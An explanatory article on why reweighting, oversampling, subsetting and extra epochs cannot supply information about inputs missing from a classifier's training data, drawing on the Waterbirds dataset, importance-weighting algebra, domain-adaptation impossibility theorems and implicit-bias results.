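# Why loss reweighting and extra training cannot repair gaps in data coverage

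## What is a coverage gap, and what do reweighting, oversampling and longer training change?

A coverage gap is a kind of input, or a combination of features, that a machine-learning model will encounter in use but that is missing from its training data. The models discussed here are classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a picture or a message, one of a fixed set of labels. Developers collect labelled examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the outputs match the labels. When the finished model fails on some kind of input, the easiest responses are to give some of the existing examples more weight, show them more often, or train for longer. Developers of safety classifiers, which label prompts or outputs as harmful or harmless, have the same options each time a failure turns up after release.

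### The Waterbirds data

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset small enough to count exactly what it contains and what it lacks. Each image shows a bird cut out of a picture from an existing collection and pasted onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

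| Group | Training images | Share | Balancing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.1 |

The label is what the model has to predict, here the kind of bird. An attribute is some other property of the input, here the background. A group is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not when the model is in use. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on the other 240. To expose such a classifier, Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set, so that the background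 there gives no information about the bird.

Average accuracy can be high despite this kind of failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted in their training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

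### Four ways of reusing the same examples

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. The loss $\ell$ is a number that is close to zero when the model gives the right label with confidence and large when it gives a wrong one. For $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and for parameters $\theta$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

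This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every image counts equally, so images of landbirds on land make up 73% of the terms in the sum and images of waterbirds on land about 1%.

Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by a factor $w_i$:

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

A common choice is to make the factor inversely proportional to the size of the example's group. The last column of the table shows these weights, scaled to average one over all the images. Each group then has a quarter of the total weight, and one image of a waterbird on land counts as much as 62 images of landbirds on land.

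Oversampling leaves the loss formula alone and changes how often each example enters it. Networks learn from small random batches, and a balanced sampler fills them by first picking one of the four groups with equal probability, then picking an image from that group. Over 4,795 draws, it picks each waterbird on land about 21 times on average and each landbird on land about a third of a time, which matches the balancing weights. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, note that the two methods are equivalent in expectation, though individual runs differ in the order and number of draws. Sagawa and colleagues implemented their weighted baseline by sampling.

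Subsetting discards examples from the large classes or groups until the sizes match. Balancing all four Waterbirds groups leaves 56 images of each, 224 in total, and discards 4,571. Developers who do not know the backgrounds can only balance the labels, which means cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113. If the cut is random, about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water remain. LaBonte and colleagues point out that balancing the classes this way can make a rare group even rarer.

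Longer training means more epochs, or passes through the training set. In their standard experiments on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues ran 300 epochs without altering the images, so the network processed the same 56 images of waterbirds on land 300 times each. Many developers do alter the images. LaBonte and colleagues, for example, flipped and cropped them at random during training. Flips and crops produce new inputs in the narrow sense that the pixels change, but they leave each bird on its original background.

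Reweighting changes the factor multiplying each image's loss, oversampling changes how often each image is drawn, subsetting removes images, and training for more epochs repeats the same images. None of these adds a kind of image that was missing from the training set.

### Rare, absent or mislabelled

Suppose a forum uses a classifier to remove threats, and its moderators notice that it does badly on one kind of message. At least three different faults could cause this.

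A kind of message may be rare in the training data. Suppose threats phrased as jokes make up 200 of 100,000 training messages, and the filter misses half of such threats in use. The data contain relevant examples, but so few that they barely affect the average loss. Real moderation data have similar imbalances. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes in its benchmark a version of CivilComments, a public set of online comments with toxicity labels. This version has 148,304 training comments, of which 1,003 are in the smallest group.

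A kind of example may also be absent from the training data. Suppose every threat in the filter's training data is in English and every Portuguese message is harmless. If the forum then becomes popular in Brazil, the filter will have to classify Portuguese threats without having been trained on any. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, created the same situation in Waterbirds by training once on all four groups and once without the 240 images of birds on the unusual background. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Losing a twentieth of the data could hardly cause that drop by itself. Random guessing would score 50% on a task with two labels, so the background was steering the second model towards the wrong label on the missing groups.

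Third, the kind may be present, perhaps in large numbers, but with the wrong label. People who report abuse often quote it. If annotators marked thousands of such reports as threats, a filter that learns successfully from those labels will delete reports. In Waterbirds, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022, *MaskTune*) found landbirds labeled "waterbird", which they attributed to similar species names, and background scenes that already contained another bird. After they corrected both problems, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues published. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the corrections, because the two figures come from separate training runs, and the details of training seem to matter a good deal, given Roder and Schweighofer's 74.9%. Most researchers still use the uncorrected version.

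Extra weight does harm when the labels are wrong. If one of the 56 "waterbirds on land" is really a landbird, balancing gives that mistake as much influence as 62 correctly labelled landbirds on land. For the forum, the remedy is to relabel the reports, because giving them more weight would make the filter delete them more reliably.

To study methods for finding weak spots in models, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built 1,235 test cases in which a model does badly on a known subset of the data. They made the subset rare (between 1% and 10% of its class), gave it noisy labels, or let the label correlate with some other feature. Their scheme has no category for subsets absent from the training data, because they assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reuses 886 public cases of these types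 and reports that the model did better on a number of the supposedly weak subsets than it did overall, so rarity does not guarantee failure.

Yang and colleagues do make room for it. They treat an input as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label, and attributes $a$, which do not. Under what they call attribute imbalance, some attributes are much less probable than others in training. Under attribute generalisation, an attribute has no probability at all in training and some in use:

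$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) > 0.$$

These cases differ in what statisticians call support, the set of inputs to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. In-distribution inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution inputs come from a different one. Out-of-distribution inputs don't always fall in a coverage gap. The balanced Waterbirds test set is out-of-distribution because its proportions differ from those in training, but all four of its groups lie within the training support. Roder and Schweighofer's reduced training set leaves two of those groups outside its support. A kind of input with a small positive probability can also be missing from a particular sample by chance, which has the same effect on a model trained on that sample.

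### What the remedies can and cannot be expected to do

Reweighting, oversampling, subsetting and training for more epochs can change how a model treats the kinds of input in its training data, and reweighting can also affect how it behaves outside that data. But none of these methods provides evidence about kinds of input that the data lack, because a missing example adds no term to the loss for a weight to multiply.

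A model's behaviour inside a gap can still change, and even improve. All inputs pass through the same parameters, so changing the loss weights can alter the model's output on inputs unlike any in its training set. If Waterbirds lacked only the waterbirds on land, extra weight on the 184 landbirds on water would penalise the rule "water means waterbird". The network might then rely on the bird's shape instead, which would also help with waterbirds on land. In this account, the helpful evidence comes from images that the data does contain. Roder and Schweighofer's results on pictures of dog breeds fit it. They tested a method that shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss, and scored it on pairings of breed and background that were absent from training. It raised worst-group accuracy in all three settings where some training images partly broke the link between breed and background,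 and lowered it in all three where the link stayed largely intact.

If no training image shows a cow off grass, the data no longer favour the right rule. As Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues note, it is then unclear whether the label "cow" refers to the animal or to the grass. Labelling by the animal and labelling by the grass both fit every example perfectly, whatever the loss weights and number of epochs. How the model labels a cow on a beach therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well.

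A model can still classify a combination correctly when its final dataset lacks it, because modern classifiers are usually pretrained and the earlier training may have covered it. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) worked with CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. With no training on Waterbirds, CLIP reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.3%. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's features, using a version of Waterbirds in which birds and backgrounds always matched, reached only 24.5%, so training on data with a gap lowered worst-group accuracy. Zaazou and Thomas then trained CLIP further on birds pasted onto random scenes, and trained the same simple classifier on the same matched data. Worst-group accuracy rose to 91.8%. The final dataset still had no waterbirds on land, but the additional CLIP training had included many. Whether a combination is missing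 therefore depends on which stage of training is examined, and success on a combination missing from the last stage may only mean that an earlier stage covered it.

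## Why can no choice of weights supply information about absent inputs?

Weights can turn an average over one population into an average over another only if the sample includes every group in the second population. Suppose retired people make up 40% of a survey's respondents but only 20% of the population. A pollster can correct the average by counting each of their answers at half weight and everyone else's at four thirds. If the survey reached no retired people at all, no set of weights will recover their opinions. Likewise, reweighting a classifier's training loss cannot supply information about kinds of inputs that are missing from the training data.

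### Where the algebra needs coverage

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ in the training distribution and $q(x)$ its probability in use. Let $f(x)$ be the quantity of interest, usually the model's loss on $x$. Developers want the average of $f$ in use, $\mathbb{E}_q[f]$, but their examples come from $p$. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by the ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the short derivation that justifies this. For a finite set of inputs it reads

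$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} f(x)\right] = \sum_{x:\,p(x)>0} p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, f(x) = \sum_{x:\,p(x)>0} q(x)\, f(x).$$

The training probability cancels, leaving a sum weighted by $q$. That sum equals $\mathbb{E}_q[f]$ only if it includes every input that matters in use. To meet this condition, the training probability must be positive wherever $q$ times $f$ is not zero (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo* lecture slides).

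If $p(x)$ is zero, the ratio has a zero in its denominator. This undefined weight never causes an error in practice, because no training example has that $x$ and so nobody ever has to compute it. The term $q(x) f(x)$ simply drops out. Putting it back gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f] = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} f(x)\right] + \sum_{x:\,p(x)=0} q(x)\, f(x).$$

The last sum equals the share of use that falls in the gap multiplied by the average loss there. Collecting more examples from $p$ does not shrink it.

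Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove the corresponding result for systems that learn from records of their own past choices, such as music recommenders. Suppose ratings run from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), and a proposed policy would spend 60% of its recommendations on songs that the old system never offered and that users would all rate −1. These songs contribute −0.6 to the policy's true average of −0.7 but nothing to the weighted estimate, which comes out at −0.1. Even with unlimited data, the policy looks as good as one that really averages −0.1.

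Many implementations divide by the sum of the weights, which hides the problem further. The weighted average then converges to the average loss over the part of use that the data covers. In effect, the developer has assumed that the model does as well in the gap as outside it.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four ways in which the training and test supports can relate. Importance weighting works when the supports match or the training support is wider. It does not work by itself when the test support is wider or the two only partly overlap. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a successful example with a wider training support, in which some training images of handwritten digits were of kinds that did not occur in the test distribution.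 The method correctly gave those images small weights and the relevant ones large weights. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), on medical prediction, gives an example of the opposite case, a dataset with no women in it, which weighting cannot repair because there are no data from women to weight.

### Two rules that fit the same birds

On the Waterbirds training set, a rule that labels each image by the bird is wrong only on the mislabelled images, while a rule that labels each image by the background is wrong on the 240 images of birds on the unusual background.

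| Training data and weights | Error of the bird rule | Error of the background rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,795 images, equal weight per image | 0% | 5.0% |
| All 4,795 images, equal weight per group | 0% | 50% |
| Without the 240 images, any weights | 0% | 0% |

With equal group weights, the background rule is right on two groups and wrong on the other two, so its error rises from 5% to 50%. Weighting is most useful here, because a model that can't fit everything now incurs a large loss for relying on the background. After the deletion, the two rules agree on every remaining image, so their weighted losses are equal whatever the weights. But the deleted groups would make up half of a balanced test set, and the background rule would be wrong on all of them. This 50% error is the missing term in the algebra above, $0.5 \times 1$, and it no longer appears in the training loss.

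Real models rarely follow just one of these rules. A small model can combine them by giving each image the score $a u + b v$, where $u$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $v$ is $+c$ for water and $-c$ for land. A positive score means "waterbird", and $c$ measures how strongly the background stands out compared with the bird. Bird and background always agree in the 4,555 remaining images, so every waterbird scores $a + bc$, every landbird scores $-(a + bc)$, and the loss depends only on $a + bc$. A waterbird on land would score $a - bc$. Many pairs of $a$ and $b$ give the same $a + bc$, and so the same loss, but differ in the sign of $a - bc$.

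Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. If it starts from $a = b = 0$, every image moves the pair $(a, b)$ in the same direction, $(1, c)$. Weights change the length of the steps and extra epochs add more of them, but $b$ stays equal to $ca$. The score of a waterbird on land is therefore $a(1 - c^2)$, with $a$ positive. Whatever the weights and the number of epochs, the model gets the missing groups right if the bird stands out more than the background ($c < 1$) and wrong if the background stands out more ($c > 1$). Adding one waterbird on land would add a step in a new direction, $(1, -c)$, which raises $a$ and lowers $b$, and the weight on that image could then affect the outcome.

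Networks are more complicated, though perhaps not by much on this dataset. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network's scores on Waterbirds were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. They also trained a network on a version of the dataset in which bird and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, which is poor but well above the 0% that a rule using only the background would get. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but on the missing combinations the background often outweighed the bird in its scores.

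That network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretraining on images made of two halves, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture, such as a car or a truck. When both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, so the networks had relied on the digit alone. In both experiments, two rules fitted the training data equally well, but the results differed. The datasets and networks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The results fit the idea that inductive bias determines which rule a network learns when the training data support both equally.

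Roder and Schweighofer tested two methods that rely on balancing, with and without the 240 images. One was group DRO, the weight-shifting method from their dog-breed experiments. The other was last-layer retraining, which keeps the network's learned features fixed and refits only its final layer, here on group-balanced data.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, all four groups | Worst-group accuracy, 240 images removed |
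|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Both methods beat ordinary training only when the rare groups were present. The difference between 33.4% and 27.6% is not much larger than the variation between runs, but last-layer retraining was clearly worse. With a vision transformer instead, all three methods scored between 20% and 22% without the 240 images. Weights can evidently change how a model behaves where data is missing, but here they did not move it towards the right rule.

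### What a large weight does to 56 photographs

Weighting has a price even when every group is present. If $n$ independent measurements have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their weighted mean is $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An unweighted mean of $n_{\text{eff}}$ measurements would have variance $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

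$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For equal group weights on Waterbirds, the formula reduces to 16 divided by the sum of the inverse group sizes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{16}{\frac{1}{3498} + \frac{1}{184} + \frac{1}{56} + \frac{1}{1057}} \approx 652.$$

A balanced average over 4,795 images is thus about as precise as an unweighted average over 652. The formula is approximate because, as Owen points out, it treats the weights as fixed, although the weight and the loss both depend on the input. The effective sample size can shrink far more than this. In one of Owen's examples, which estimates the chance that a ten-task software project overruns badly, 10,000 weighted simulations had an effective sample size of 4.9, and a single simulation carried 43% of the weight.

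The effective sample size of 652 applies to the average over all four groups. For waterbirds on land alone, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 56. If a fixed rule is wrong on a quarter of such birds, an estimate of its error rate from 56 photographs has a standard error of about 5.8 percentage points. Equal group weights give these photographs as much influence as 1,199 unweighted images, and 1,199 separate photographs would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. Counting each of the 56 about 21 times leaves it at 5.8, because the copies contain no new birds, poses or lighting.

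A network can also fit the peculiarities of 56 photographs more easily than those of 3,498. Sagawa and colleagues saw this in a Group DRO model strongly regularised to limit memorisation of its training data. Its accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower on the largest.

Effective sample size does not help detect a gap. After the 240 images are deleted, balancing the two remaining groups gives an effective sample size of about 3,247, five times the earlier figure, because the images that needed large weights are gone. *Mandoline* (2021), which concerns estimating a model's accuracy on new data, describes a similar pattern. When the training and target supports barely overlap, the few training examples inside the overlap get very high weights and the effective sample size drops. When the supports don't overlap,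 weights estimated by a suitably constrained classifier can stay moderate. A developer who looks only for extreme weights is therefore more likely to notice thin coverage than missing coverage.

### Guarantees that weaken as coverage thins

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how much a weighted training error can reveal about error in use. Their bounds depend on the second moment of the weights, $d_2 = \mathbb{E}_p[w^2] = \sum_x q(x)^2/p(x)$. Take a single rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data, with a loss between 0 and 1. Let $M$ be the largest possible weight. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

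$$\text{error in use} \;\le\; \text{weighted training error} + \frac{2M \ln(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\, d_2 \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the Waterbirds training set is a random sample from a population with the same group proportions. For equal group weights, $M$ is 21.4 and $d_2$ is about 7.35. At 95% confidence, a rule with no training errors then has a balanced error of at most 10.5%, which still allows an error of 42% on one of the four groups. The bound also loosens as the number of possible rules grows. Training chooses among a vast number of them, so the bound in this form is not useful for a large network.

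The bound weakens as waterbirds on land become rarer in training, because $d_2$ grows. They contribute 5.35 of its current value of 7.35. If their share of the training distribution fell from 1.2% to one in 10,000, while their share in use stayed at a quarter, they would contribute 625. Keeping the square-root term as small as before would then take about 85 times as many images. At a share of zero, $d_2$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with $d_2$, so this dependence is not just a weakness of their proof.

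The support condition can also hold formally but help little in practice. In one of their experiments, the training and target distributions were mixtures of bell curves, which are positive everywhere. When the training curves had 0.3 times the spread of the target curves, the weighted method's error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times the spread, the method learned fairly quickly. For such curves, the second moment of the weights is finite only if this ratio exceeds about 0.71.

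### Two labellings that fit the same data

The bounds above concern one method, importance weighting. Could a cleverer algorithm do better? Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered every possible algorithm that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the distribution in use. They examined three assumptions that researchers often make:

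- Covariate shift: any given input has the same correct label, or the same probability of each label, in training and in use.
- Similar inputs: wherever two candidate rules disagree, inputs from that region are about equally common in training and in use.
- A shared good rule: at least one candidate rule has a low error in both settings.

Earlier work had shown that the second and third together are enough for ordinary training to succeed. Covariate shift combined with only one of the others is not enough. With either combination, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is some correct labelling that gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

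The proof builds two labellings that agree on every training input and disagree on every input the classifier meets in use. Waterbirds without the 240 images has the same structure if the classifier is used only on the two missing groups. The bird rule and the background rule both match every training image and give opposite answers on every image in use. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time under one labelling is wrong 90% of the time under the other, so any classifier must be wrong at least half the time under one of them. Unlabelled photographs of waterbirds on land would not by themselves show which rule is correct, since they are consistent with both.

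Two of the three assumptions hold in this example. A pelican is a waterbird wherever it stands, so there is covariate shift, and the bird rule is good in both settings. The inputs are not similar in the required sense, because inputs on which the two rules disagree have probability zero in training and one in use.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that weighting can do harm even when the training data cover the inputs in use. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Each candidate rule assigns 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7, which mislabels 10% of the training inputs. If all inputs in use lie between 0.9 and 1, weighting the training data towards that range moves the threshold to 1, and the error in use falls from 100% to zero. But if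 the labels in that range were 0 in use, the same weighting would raise the error from zero to 100%. The labelled training data and the unlabelled inputs are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart. Weighting towards the inputs in use is therefore safe only if those inputs have the same labels in use as in training.

### When a model can still be right in a gap

These theorems prove that some bad case exists for each algorithm, not that a model must fail on absent inputs. If a classifier has an error of at least 50% under one labelling, it has at most 50% under the opposite one, and may make no mistakes. The theorems also don't show how often bad cases arise, and real labels are not chosen by an adversary. But the argument does show that a low training loss, however weighted, is not evidence of success on absent inputs.

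Labeling absent inputs correctly requires an assumption that links them to the inputs in the data. One such assumption is that the score is linear, as in the model $a u + b v$. This assumption was not enough when both unusual groups were missing, because bird and background never varied separately. If only the waterbirds on land are missing, labeling the 184 landbirds on water correctly requires $-a + bc < 0$, or $a > bc$. A waterbird on land then scores $a - bc$, which is positive, so the model labels it correctly without having trained on one. This conclusion depends on the form of the score. If the two separate features could not describe how waterbirds on land look, fitting the other three groups would not guarantee correct labels for the fourth.

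The same dependence appears in recommender systems. Sachdeva and colleagues consider filling in predicted ratings for songs that the old system never offered. The quality of the estimate then depends on the quality of the predictions, and the records contain no ratings of those songs to check the predictions against.

A known symmetry can also link observed inputs to absent ones. If changing the background never changes the correct label, then a waterbird seen on water would have the same label on land. Roder and Schweighofer used this assumption when they cut birds out of the 4,555 remaining images and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.2%, far above that of ordinary training on the same photographs. The method required people to mark where the bird was in 287 images, and it depended on the assumption being true. If the surroundings help determine the label,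 as when telling wild animals from captive ones, the same procedure would teach the model to ignore useful evidence.

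## Why does the effect of reweighting often fade during training?

Weights can also lose their effect on groups that the training data does contain. On the full Waterbirds training set, equal group weights strongly discourage a model from using the background rule, but only if it has to get some images wrong. A large network, like the one that Sagawa and colleagues trained, can get them all right, and once every loss is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 21 changes little. Many parameter settings then fit the data perfectly, and the outcome depends on which of them training moves towards. In the cases that theorists understand best, the weights don't affect this.

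### Two points and a moving boundary

The smallest example has one training point per class. Place a positive example at $x = +1$ with weight $a$, and a negative example at $x = -1$ with weight $c$. The model gives each input the score $wx + b$, where $w$ is the slope and $b$ the offset, and a positive score means the positive class. The boundary between the classes lies where the score is zero, at $x = -b/w$. With the exponential loss, a simpler relative of the losses that most classifiers use, the weighted total is

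$$L = a\,e^{-(w+b)} + c\,e^{-(w-b)}.$$

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the two parameters at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,e^{-(w+b)} + c\,e^{-(w-b)}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,e^{-(w+b)} - c\,e^{-(w-b)}.$$

The rate for $w$ is always positive. Both points are already on the correct side, but the loss keeps falling as their scores get larger, so $w$ grows without limit. The offset settles where its two terms cancel, at $a e^{-b} = c e^{b}$, which gives

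$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{a}{c}.$$

The weights determine the offset, but the boundary depends on the offset divided by a slope that keeps growing. With $a/c = 256$, the offset is 2.77. When the slope $w$ is 10, the boundary is at $-0.28$, so the model labels a new input at $-0.2$ as positive. When $w$ is 100, the boundary is at $-0.03$, so the model labels the same input as negative. As $w$ keeps growing, the boundary approaches the midpoint, where it would have been with equal weights.

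The effect of reweighting fades because the loss is exponential in an example's score $m$. Since $a\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log a)}$, giving an example a weight of 256 is the same as subtracting about 5.5 from its score before computing the loss. This subtraction matters a great deal when scores are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500.

The example is a poor guide to timing, however. The slope grows only logarithmically with training time, so going from $w = 10$ to $w = 100$ takes about $10^{39}$ times as long as reaching $w = 10$.

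### The maximum-margin result

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version for linear models. Their theorem requires training data that some linear rule can classify perfectly, a loss with an exponential tail (such as the logistic loss), and small enough steps. The parameters then grow roughly as

$$\mathbf{w}(t) \approx \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t,$$

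where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training points is as large as possible. As the scores grow, the losses of distant points shrink exponentially faster than those of the nearest ones, and soon only the nearest points affect the direction of the steps. The theorem has no separate offset, but adding a constant input of 1 to every example supplies one. In the two-point example, the maximum-margin boundary is the midpoint.

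Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why the weights don't affect the solution. Giving an example a whole-number weight, such as 5, is the same as including it that many times. The copies are all at the same point, so the distance from the boundary to the nearest point doesn't change, and neither does the solution. The same argument applies to oversampling.

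Training approaches the maximum-margin direction slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that for almost all datasets the loss falls as $1/t$, while the distance from that direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) object in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that maximum-margin behaviour therefore appears very late in training, even in linear models. This behaviour may explain only part of why loss weights stop mattering within a few hundred epochs in real networks.

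### Experiments on cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton started this line of research in 2019, when they discovered that the effect of loss weights fades during training. They trained convolutional networks, a standard kind of image classifier, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. The weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled "dog" followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights, and all the networks without regularisation had a test accuracy between 80% and 85%.

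Networks trained with different weightings also tended to agree on individual images. Byrd and Lipton trained nine networks for each of 17 weightings and took a majority vote within each nine. On average, 82% of the weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting but had different random starting points. Voting removes some random variation, so the two numbers are not quite comparable, but they suggest that the weighting had little lasting effect. The effect faded even when the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

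They found the same pattern in text when they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically train BERT on a new task for three or four epochs, so they probably stop training many weighted models while the weights still have an effect.

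Three changes to the training preserved an effect:

- L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. In the two-point example it would stop $w$ at a finite value and leave the boundary off-centre. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters, and it did not preserve the effect.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals between a network's layers. A network with it still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, and the response vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed it. They could not say why, because the final scores grew large with it as well.
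- Subsetting had a clear and lasting effect. After the researchers discarded images of one class, the networks labelled more test images as the other class, and weighting the loss did not correct this. Discarding images can remove the ones nearest the boundary, while weighting leaves every image in place.

L2 regularisation is an awkward remedy because, as Byrd and Lipton point out, the effect of a 10:1 weight then depends on the strength of a penalty that developers usually choose for other reasons.

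In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated much of this work with weights of up to 128:1. The shares of "dog" labels converged after around 230 of 500 epochs. L2 regularisation again preserved some of the effect on balanced data, while dropout did not. When one class had up to 16 times as many training images as the other, weighting didn't help, with or without L2 regularisation. Vo also tried to correct for a changed mix of animals and vehicles within broader classes, but all the models scored about 50% in testing, including the one trained without any shift, so that experiment provides little evidence about weighting.

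Vo's experiment on two interlocking crescents of points shows more directly that the fading depends on whether the model can separate the classes. The boundary of a linear model, which cannot separate the crescents, still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small network separated them completely, and its final predictions did not depend on the weights.

### What the proofs cover

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how weights enter the approach to the maximum-margin solution. For a linear model on separable data, with weights between $1/M$ and $M$, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after $t$ steps is at most a constant times

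$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, \mathbf{w}) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the vector of example weights, scaled to sum to one, and $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin. The distribution $p^*$ describes how much each of the $n$ examples contributes to the maximum-margin boundary, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights are from it. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can change how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. If the data are not separable, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that concerns the inseparable examples.

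Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result for networks. They use a small L2-type penalty and let it shrink towards zero. The margin then approaches its maximum whatever the weights, provided that the network can separate the data, the loss has an exponential tail, and multiplying all the parameters by a constant only rescales the scores (which rules out the usual offset terms). This does not prove that the weights make no difference, because two networks can have the same margin and still label new inputs differently.

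Many methods, such as Group DRO, change the weights during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to such methods in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Their clearest argument concerns a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained to predict numbers with the squared loss. Each training step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, only one parameter setting reachable by such steps fits all the data. Any reweighting scheme that brings the training loss to zero must therefore end at that setting, however the weights change.

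For other models they need more assumptions:

| Model and loss | What Zhai and colleagues prove | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | Same final parameters as ordinary training | None, if the training loss reaches zero |
| Linear, logistic loss | Same maximum-margin direction | Each stays above some positive level, if the training loss reaches zero and the direction settles |
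| Very wide network, squared loss | Nearly the same outputs as ordinary training | Each settles at a positive constant |
| Very wide network, logistic loss, L2 penalty | Same labels as a maximum-margin model where that model is confident enough, if the network fits the training data closely | Each settles at a positive constant |

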